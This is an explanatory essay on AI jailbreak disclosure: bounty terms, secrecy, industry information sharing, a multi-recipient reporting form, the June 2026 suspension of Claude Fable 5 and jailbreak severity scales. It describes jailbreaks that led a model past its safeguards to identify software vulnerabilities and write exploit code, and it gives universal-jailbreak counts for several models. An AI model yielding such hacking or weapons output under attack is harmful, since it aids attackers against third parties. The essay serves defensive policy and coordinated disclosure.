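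OpenAI pays more for the most serious conventional bugs than for jailbreaks. In November, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that an exceptional finding in the company's security programme could earn $172,000 with bonuses, over three times the jailbreak reward. But the basic reward for a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT is at most $30,000, less than a universal biology jailbreak earns. The jailbreak reward is therefore not obviously unfair, and the secrecy is a stronger ground for complaint.

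### The developers' reasons

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept the need for secrecy before a jailbreak is fixed. If the jailbreak drew out information about weapons, the model's answers remain dangerous after the fix. The full prompt may also still be useful to attackers, because a new classifier can block one technique without removing the underlying weakness, and an attacker could look for a variation of the old prompt that works.

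OpenAI's five test questions also need to stay confidential. If participants published them, later applicants could tailor their prompts to those questions, and outsiders would learn which biological knowledge the company most wants to protect. A bounty like this also invites people to extract weapons information, so it makes sense to find out who they are first.

None of this explains why a researcher should need permission to reveal that a developer took four months to fix a serious jailbreak. Secrecy that broad mainly protects the company's reputation, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue.

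Anthropic has written that, without paid reporting channels, a malicious researcher may be tempted to sell a jailbreak on the black market. The same reasoning counts against very restrictive terms, since they make the legitimate channel less attractive.

Google's position is different and mostly concerns which channel should handle jailbreak reports. Piao and colleagues quote its explanation that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to eliminate completely. Security bounties usually pay for ways of attacking other people's accounts and data, and jailbreaking a chatbot doesn't break into anyone's account. Google also argues that the potential for abuse is often inherent in a product's features, so reports of it need a separate channel.

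That is a reasonable argument for keeping jailbreaks out of the vulnerability programme, but it does not justify the lack of a suitable alternative, because a jailbreak that helps someone make a nerve agent could kill people outside the session. A dedicated channel would attract many trivial reports, but Google could set a minimum standard. OpenAI, for example, excludes jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone can find with a search engine.

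### Grading and the fix

If a programme accepts the student, the developer decides whether her jailbreak counts. To win the main prize in the GPT-5.5 round, a prompt had to get the model to answer all five questions from a fresh chat, without triggering moderation, in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI could make a smaller award for partial success.

The contest's rules are clear enough, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that participants cannot see the rubric the company uses to grade answers. Developers also grade jailbreaks differently, so one may treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another gives it little attention. Anthropic and several partners have since published a shared scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks used for hacking.

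Contacts inside the companies are of limited help in getting jailbreaks fixed. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models before release for many of the leading developers, and he knows people at others. In FAR.AI's experience, developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of policies mentioning AI set out some timetable for replying to reports or resolving them, compared with 31% of other policies. However, a developer could meet many of these commitments by replying promptly, without fixing the problem.

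This testimony comes from two critics, one of whom leads an organisation that sells or supplies the kind of testing they want more of. But their account of the agreements relies on the companies' own wording, and outsiders could verify the changes they propose. They call on developers to publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in, say, biosecurity to judge whether a jailbreak qualifies. Ideally, a researcher who disagreed with the grade could appeal to an independent specialist. If the company overruled the specialist, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

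The essay also calls for reporting channels that stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm. OpenAI had partly met this demand the month before the essay appeared by making its biology programme permanent, but that change did not help researchers who had found jailbreaks for chemical weapons or hacking.

### Publication

Once the developer has fixed the jailbreak, the student may want to write about it. If she signed one of the stricter agreements, she needs the company's consent. If she never joined a programme, no confidentiality agreement stops her from posting the entire prompt on X, even before the fix. The current arrangement therefore restricts researchers who go through official channels more than those who don't.

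Longpre and colleagues report that many jailbreaks end up on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, and attribute this partly to confusion about where to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that researchers who feel mistreated may publish for attention, in retaliation or to force a quick fix. They point to an independent researcher who recently published six vulnerabilities in Microsoft's products. That case involved conventional software, so it is an example of what frustrated researchers can do, but not evidence of how often they do it with jailbreaks.

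The proposed compromise would keep only harmful answers and full prompts secret in the long run. The student might then publish which models were vulnerable, how severe the problem was and how long each developer took to respond. Readers could compare the companies, and someone hoping to make a nerve agent would learn little of use.

### Warning the other developers

The student's jailbreak works on three companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is legally ambiguous whether she may still warn the other two after signing an agreement with one. The wording they quote suggests she may not. Anthropic's weapons programme requires express consent for disclosure to anyone outside it, which includes rival developers, and OpenAI's agreement covers all findings. A court might read the terms more generously, but a student is unlikely to want to test that. She would probably do better to warn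 the other developers before signing anything, if she can find out how to reach them.

The first developer can also warn other developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, runs the main arrangement for this. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a hearing in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models are not among them.

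All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers weaknesses in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks, as well as threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary. The full text is not public, as a commenter noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how members enforce it.

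There is some evidence that members of the Frontier Model Forum use their information-sharing agreement. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them make their models safer. Longpre and colleagues saw little sign of developers sharing reports with competitors, but the Forum's exchanges are private, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Without figures, outsiders can't tell whether members share most of the serious jailbreaks or only a few. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

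The companies may have a stronger incentive to cooperate against people who copy their models than against jailbreaks. A blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, relays a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts at *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. If the report is right, direct competitors can share sensitive information through the Forum. But distillation threatens all three companies' revenue, whereas a jailbreak that one company has fixed is mainly a problem for its rivals.

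So if the student signs with OpenAI and tells no one else, her warning may still reach Google through the Forum, but she would have no way of knowing whether it had. The agreement would not help if one of the vulnerable chatbots belonged to SpaceXAI.

### One form, several recipients

FLARE-AI lets reporters choose who receives their report. The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the submission and brings up advice on which authorities to contact. The other two answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are required, but someone with a lot of evidence can fill in as many as 30.

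The student would name the three chatbots, describe the flaw and say whether she plans to publish. The form would then suggest the three developers as recipients, along with suitable coordinators, government agencies and incident databases. The software would send a copy to each recipient she chose, by email or through a direct connection to the recipient's system. The report has a standard structure that other programs can read, and FLARE-AI can convert it to the layout that a body such as CERT/CC expects. Developers receive the technical details, while incident databases receive only information suitable for the public.

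She could also download the report and send it herself. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, so there is no central collection of unfixed flaws for an attacker to steal. She can leave out her name, but the developer would then find it harder to ask her questions or agree on a publication date with her.

The people who receive reports helped shape the form. Developers wanted to know which version of a model was involved and whether the reporter had used it through a website, another company's app or a direct connection, because they may need this to find the fault. Researchers wanted as few questions as possible. The form shows extra questions only when they are relevant, which is a sensible compromise, but Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

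The bigger limitation is that FLARE-AI only delivers the report. It cannot make anyone read the report, decide how serious the jailbreak is or persuade three companies to agree on a publication date. Barton-Cooper got no reply from xAI, even though his message had reached the right address, as far as he could tell.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

FLARE-AI grew out of a broader plan. In 2025 Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors made three proposals, which Longpre and Appel summarise:

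- **Researchers** would submit standardised flaw reports, with statistics on how often the problem occurs.
- **Developers** would run reporting programmes that cover safety as well as security, with bounties and a safe harbor for researchers unless there was evidence that they had broken the published rules.
- **A Disclosure Coordination Center** would pass reports to everyone affected, set the length of the embargo for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time.

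The form largely provides the standardised report and does part of the Center's routing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do the rest. It would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade every jailbreak by the same rubric and bring in specialists to check dangerous answers. It would then tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo. Afterwards, it would help researchers publish and pay them from a fund that developers contribute to. It would also release figures on how often and how severely each model was jailbroken, and how long the fixes took.

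This would solve several of the student's problems. She would submit one report and sign one agreement, and that agreement would not stop the other developers from hearing about the jailbreak. The developer would no longer be the only one to judge how severe it is. The public would get figures that only the companies have now.

CERT/CC can publish a software maker's unpatched flaws after 45 days. A clearinghouse would have less power over AI developers, because no responsible body would publish a working method for getting nerve agent instructions out of a chatbot, and the developers would know that. The clearinghouse could instead announce that a named company had left a severe jailbreak open past the deadline. This would give attackers a hint about where to look, so it should be a last resort, but without some penalty a developer could easily ignore the clearinghouse.

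Security would also be harder than it is for FLARE-AI. The clearinghouse would have to keep jailbreaks to grade them and track the fixes, and attackers would have a strong incentive to steal a collection of working jailbreaks for every major model. Longpre and colleagues warn about this danger in any system that centralises flaws. The staff would also need permission to try each jailbreak on every company's models, including those of companies that had not joined. Otherwise, they would not know which developers to warn.

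The clearinghouse would have a conflict of interest, because it would grade the failures of the developers who fund its bounties and perhaps much else. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict, since the companies they rate often pay them. Publishing the rubric and the overall results would make favouritism easier to spot, and some public funding would reduce the temptation.

These difficulties are more manageable for hacking jailbreaks than for weapons jailbreaks. A common severity scale for hacking jailbreaks already exists, Anthropic lets researchers report them to other vendors, and FLARE-AI sends reports to CERT/CC, which has decades of experience with embargoes. A clearinghouse could reasonably start with hacking jailbreaks. Weapons jailbreaks would need specialist graders and much stricter security, probably with a government's help. They are also the ones that researchers outside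 the official programmes currently have no safe way to report.

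## Judging how serious a jailbreak is: the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Deciding how to respond to a jailbreak requires judging how serious it is. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic judged the same jailbreak very differently. As a result, Anthropic's customers lost access to its newest model, Claude Fable 5, for nearly three weeks. The company then drafted a scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are.

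### From release to return

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore gave it only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic gave it much stronger safeguards. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

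Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon had got past those safeguards. Their prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order under US export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

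Anthropic objected publicly the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* apologised to customers and called the order a misunderstanding. Anthropic said the government's letter contained no specific details of the concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new launches of frontier models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

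Negotiations took a little over two weeks. On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported technique and made several promises to the government about testing and sharing information. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

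### Who knew about the Amazon report

Under coordinated disclosure, Amazon would have told Anthropic first, since only Anthropic could fix the model. Whether it did so is not publicly known.

Officials had heard of the jailbreak by June 12, and CyberScoop reported that a threat intelligence report from Amazon had alarmed the administration. By that evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it *believed* was the basis of the order. That wording suggests the government had not confirmed which document it was relying on. CNAS writes that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, which implies someone had already raised it with the company. Anthropic mentions no earlier request in its June 12 statement or its June 30 account of the episode.

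The public learned of the jailbreak on June 12 from Anthropic, which did not name Amazon. Others had already identified Amazon by the time Anthropic named it on June 30. CNAS also refers to successful jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies, but Anthropic's later timeline covers only Amazon's.

Amazon had several ways to reach Anthropic privately. It sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service and is a Glasswing partner, and both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose information-sharing agreement covers this kind of finding. If Amazon told only the government, it bypassed the one company that could fix the flaw. Its conduct is much easier to defend if it told both at once, or went to officials after an unsatisfactory reply from Anthropic. The reporting system proposed by Kolt and colleagues would send reports of dangerous flaws to governments as well as developers.

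### Two views of one finding

Anthropic's main argument was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. When the company tried to reproduce Amazon's results on other models, it found that its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. In its June statement, Anthropic had said the vulnerabilities it saw were minor, relatively simple and previously known.

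Anthropic also said that no one had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of testing by the company, the US government, AISI and private groups. Later evidence supports this. In July, FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models, counting a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or hacking. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 for Grok 4.5. But FAR.AI calls its attacks basic, and more skilled testers have done better. According to CNAS, Anthropic said at launch that AISI had developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. CNAS does not call that jailbreak universal, so Anthropic's claim may well be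 accurate, but it does not show that Fable 5 is hard to jailbreak.

The government published much less of its reasoning. CNAS quotes the administration describing its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, officials saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem. The article also quotes David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, who hoped Anthropic would fix the issue and Fable would then go back on sale.

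There is a reasonable argument for caution that does not depend on the vulnerabilities themselves. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities, and Amazon had found a gap in those safeguards within days. The researchers' results showed the least that someone could get through that gap. Anthropic's comparison with other models covered only the vulnerabilities in the report, and a skilled attacker with a month to work might have extracted something worse. On June 12, officials could not have known what else the technique could extract.

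That would have justified urgent testing, and perhaps a short pause. It does less to justify a nationality-based order that came without technical details and also cut off defenders. Anthropic later reported that the technique had exposed none of Mythos's distinctive abilities. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department testing body, had examined the safeguards from before and after the fix and judged both extraordinarily strong. That reported verdict on the original safeguards is hard to reconcile with the order.

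Some accounts of the episode mix in an unrelated claim by Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker who announced around the time of the launch that he had broken Fable 5. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports Anthropic's reply that the demonstration did not bypass the model's safety classifiers. Fable 5 has several layers of protection, so a prompt can overcome the model's training to refuse without getting past the classifiers. The claim remains disputed, and Anthropic attributes the government's order to Amazon's report.

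### The safety margin

Whether Amazon's technique counts as a serious jailbreak depends partly on what Fable 5's classifiers were there to block. Anthropic divides computer security requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
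| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing how malware works | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Anthropic calls this precautionary blocking the *safety margin*. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would annoy legitimate users.

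Anthropic calls a jailbreak *minor* if it only unlocks things inside the classifier's margin, which the company blocked as a precaution. A *narrow harmful* jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a *universal* jailbreak is more serious than either. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30, including Amazon's, as minor.

Anthropic's description of Amazon's technique as reaching only routine defensive work fits the company's own categories well for the vulnerabilities, because other models could find them. It fits less well for the exploit code, because Anthropic lists writing exploits as high-risk dual use and says it blocks their automatic generation. The company had also left the exploit code out of its June 12 statement. Even Haiku 4.5 could write this exploit, which is a good reason to think the code did little harm, but by Anthropic's own list,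 the classifiers let through a kind of output they were supposed to stop.

### The fix and its cost

The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, because Anthropic changed the filter and not the model's abilities.

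The security benefit of the fix looks small given the diversion, because Opus 4.8 is one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. The fix may still have been worthwhile if it blocked a route to something more dangerous, but it can hardly have kept these particular vulnerabilities from anyone.

Legitimate users had more requests blocked by mistake. Anthropic did not say how many more, so outsiders cannot weigh the increase against the 99%. The classifiers also flag people who are only reading about the subject. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article on the episode, reports that its writer asked Fable 5 to find recent research on jailbreaks and was diverted to Opus 4.8.

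Anthropic's new HackerOne channel gives researchers outside its invitation-only programmes an obvious place to send a finding like Amazon's. The company also set up a team to monitor its most important reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic does not count tricks that only reveal the hidden instructions it gives Claude, which it publishes anyway. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, welcomed the channel because jailbreaks had long counted for little in bug bounties.

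### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. For nearly two decades, software security has had the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on an equivalent for jailbreaks that help with hacking. In early July it published a draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale.

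An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or models can do the same | Expert-level results, or much faster work by experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and tasks |
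| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it confidential | Already public |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking skill the attacker still needs, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with AI models the jailbreak requires. If a jailbroken model produces twenty supposed vulnerabilities and only an expert can tell which two are real, the capability gain score falls because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. A technique that requires a lot of patient prompting is harder to weaponize, but it could still produce something that would impress a professional hacker.

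The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. But if capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is.

Assessors may then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic suggests three reasons for raising it. The model may have produced something alarming in its own right, such as a previously unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software. The developer may have no quick fix for the jailbreak. Or the jailbreak may be much more dangerous when combined with others that haven't been fixed.

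Anthropic published examples with the draft. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack would be rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that gets a model to explain a standard database attack of the kind found in common tutorials would be rated CJS-0. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity.

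### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

The most instructive example involves Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021 in very widely used logging software. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it at different times.

Suppose the jailbreak happens in December 2021, when no other tool can find Log4Shell. To illustrate, an assessor might give it 4 for capability gain, the maximum on that axis, because the model has done the work of a top expert. The technique finds only this one vulnerability, so breadth is 0. It takes moderate effort to use, which might earn 2 for ease of weaponization, and it is hard to obtain, which might earn 1 for discoverability. The total is 7. The assessor could also raise the resulting level, because Anthropic intended that option for cases like an unknown hole in software that half the internet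 relies on.

If somebody used the same technique on the same model today, the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is therefore 0. The other three scores would still add up to 3, but the assessor would not consider them. The rating is lower because an attacker can now do more without the model, even though the model does exactly the same thing in both cases.

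By the same logic, Amazon's finding would presumably be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of other models were sound. The government's order was the kind of response one might expect to a finding rated CJS-4.

### When rival models are just as dangerous

Anthropic considers a jailbreak less serious when other companies' models are equally unsafe. It reasons that a jailbreak only adds to the danger if it gives attackers something they could not already get. Suspending Fable 5 for everyone does not stop an attacker who can do the same work with Kimi K2.7.

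The objection is that every developer can use this reasoning. If each treats its own jailbreaks as minor because its rivals' models are no safer, nobody has to fix anything. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected a similar excuse for publishing dangerous research, that a rival group would soon publish it anyway. According to FAR.AI's figures, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5, while the search on Fable 5 had failed after more than $14,200. If assessors compared every jailbreak with what a jailbroken Grok could do, the least careful developer would set the standard for every developer.

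Other scales rate a jailbreak as more serious if it works on more models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score out of 10, with 25% based on the share of AI vendors whose models are affected, 15% on the share of models affected, 30% on how many subjects the technique works for, and 30% on how well the model answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models scores 6.95. With the other components unchanged, it would score 8.4 if it affected every vendor and model, and about 5 if it affected only one vendor and one model.

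The two approaches are largely compatible. 0DIN counts how many models the same technique unlocks, while Anthropic compares the result with what attackers can already get. A technique that unlocks five companies' models is worse than one that unlocks a single model, and the companies need to coordinate their fixes. But if all five models already do the task for anyone who asks, without a jailbreak, unlocking a sixth adds little.

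The comparison is therefore fair if assessors count only what other models do without a jailbreak. Anthropic did roughly this in June, when it said that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without any bypass. Open-weight models are the best basis for comparison because nobody can withdraw them, whereas a rival may later tighten the safeguards on a hosted model. A low score is also a better argument against suspending a model than against fixing the jailbreak. Anthropic made a fix for Amazon's technique even though it considered the technique minor.

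A gradual drift in scores is harder to deal with. As ordinary tools improve, the same behaviour will keep scoring lower, even if attackers using those tools do more damage each year. A score measures how much one jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, so governments need another measure of how dangerous the tools have become overall.

### Narrow but catastrophic

Adding scores can hide an extreme one. Suppose a jailbreak works only once, after weeks of skilled effort, but reveals an unknown way into a national power grid's control systems. With illustrative scores, it might get 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 1 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability, a total of 5. A popular prompt that gives beginners slight help with several kinds of attack might get 1, 2, 2 and 2 on the same measures, a total of 7. Most people would much rather deal with the popular prompt,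 even though its total is higher.

Anthropic's answer is to let assessors raise a level. Its first suggested reason for doing so is a specific output severe enough to demand a response on its own, and the vulnerability in the power grid fits that description. This is probably the right approach for rare cases that no formula would anticipate, and the ban on lowering scores stops a developer from using its discretion to excuse itself. But the draft doesn't require an assessor to raise the level, and the assessor may be the same developer that would have to act on a higher one. A stricter rule would set a minimum level for any jailbreak with the top score for capability gain.

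Discoverability has a similar weakness. A jailbreak scores 0 on that axis if a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, so the total is lowest when the developer has the best chance to fix the problem quietly. If the technique then leaks, the score jumps. Developers would do better to decide how fast to fix a jailbreak based on the score it would have if it became public.

The scale also leaves out where people are using the model. Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an AI agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The CVSS scores used in software security also leave out whether anyone is exploiting a vulnerability and how exposed a particular organisation is. The US cybersecurity agency has stopped using such scores to set deadlines for federal agencies' repairs. Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations will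 not adjust a jailbreak's score to their own circumstances, because most never did so with CVSS.

CNAS proposes four axes that fill part of this gap. They are *depth*, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an AI agent; how many subjects it works for; how dangerous the results are; and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. CNAS wants the government to match its response to the overall risk, but does not suggest adding the axes up. Responses would range from having the developer block one technique, to checking users' identities, to cutting off public access. The government could also strengthen the defences of likely targets, which would help no matter which model the attackers used.

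### Who should do the scoring

Anthropic wrote the draft weeks after a jailbreak had shut down its main product, and the draft supports its view that the shutdown was unjustified. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most, but says the company is trying to write the rules for the whole industry. Resilient Cyber approves of the four axes but objects to AI companies running the scale, arguing that it will always lack credibility if the companies it is used to judge are in charge of it. The newsletter recommends giving the work to an independent body, preferably OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that OWASP project, so he or she also has a stake in who runs the scale.

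CNAS proposes giving the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency. They would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and decide when it was safe to tell the public. They could probably get access that a non-profit could not. However, the government's handling of Fable 5 gives little confidence that it would be open. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House was also keeping its new framework for testing frontier models private, and that critics found the rules unclear.

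Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a middle option in which an independent body would test advanced models for dangerous abilities. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the body would be based partly on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate one another under government supervision. Hassabis cited the restrictions on Fable and Mythos as evidence that the industry needs predictable procedures and expert review.

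Scoring needs to be fast as well as independent, and a developer can start within hours of a jailbreak because it has the model, the logs and the staff. A sensible arrangement would let the developer act on its own provisional score while an outside body with access to several companies' models checked it. Capability gain would be the most important part to check, because it can reduce the whole score to zero and the developer would benefit most from finding that everyone else's models are just as capable.

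### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* notes that Anthropic helped found the Forum and may have contributed to the framework, though the publication could not confirm the contribution. The Forum's framework also covers only hacking, so there is still no equivalent for jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons.

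The new framework keeps the four axes under slightly different names and scores each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up a jailbreak's severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. The assessor adds the two parts to get a rating from low to critical. Under the Forum's definitions, a jailbreak gets 3 for scope if it works without redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. It gets 0 for ease of discovery if finding it takes privileged access or huge amounts of computing.

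Two of the changes bear on the objections to Anthropic's draft. First, capability gain now sets both a floor and a ceiling on the rating. That should help with the power grid case and stop a popular but nearly useless prompt from rating highly. Second, the Forum stresses that a zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless, and that the developer should still deal with it using its ordinary policies and the usual security ratings. That weakens the excuse that rivals are no better, although the Forum still measures capability gain against the tools and models that exist at the time.

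It is still an open question who should own the framework, since the Forum's members are the companies whose models it would rate. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

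## Dangerous abilities that developers find in their own models

Testing sometimes shows that a new model is very good at something dangerous, which is a different problem from a jailbreak that the developer can block. An early example is a model that can find unknown security holes in hospital software. Nobody has attacked a hospital with it, but other developers will probably build models with the same ability before long, and attackers will get hold of one. Hospitals and their software vendors need to hear about the ability before then, and the vendors also need the details of each hole the model has found.

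### How testers find a dangerous ability

Developers test a model before release, and sometimes partway through training, by giving it tasks an attacker would have to carry out. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how the institute's tests have become harder since 2023. They began as questions in a chat, then added exercises in breaking into practice systems, and now include multi-step simulated attacks. According to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

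An intruder often has to combine several weaknesses to take control of a system. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to do this most concerned Anthropic's testers. The model could turn separate vulnerabilities into working components and assemble them into a complete attack.

These tests have known weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and non-profits for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. Several feared that existing tests would miss the dangers that worried them most. Interviewees also said a test built for one company's model may be hard to run on another's, so two developers could reach different conclusions about equally dangerous models.

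### What developers promise to tell governments

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous abilities and sets thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In the versions in force at the end of 2025, their promises about governments differed:

- **Anthropic** promised to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection.
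- **Google DeepMind** aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a threshold and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.
- **OpenAI** promised to publish its test results and its reasons for releasing a model, but made no specific promise to notify a government.

Anthropic's promise was the strongest because it depended only on what the model could do. Google DeepMind could stay silent about an equally capable model if it judged its own safeguards sufficient, which is the judgement a government would most want to check.

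Some governments now test models themselves. *Policy Pulse* reported in May 2026 that CAISI, the US testing body, had signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to examine models before release. Officials who run their own tests don't have to rely on a developer to report that its model has crossed a threshold.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it would not release the model generally. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that the company's older Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

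Mythos Preview went much further, finding thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Breakthrough* lists a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, and a chain of vulnerabilities in the core of Linux that could give an attacker full control of a machine.

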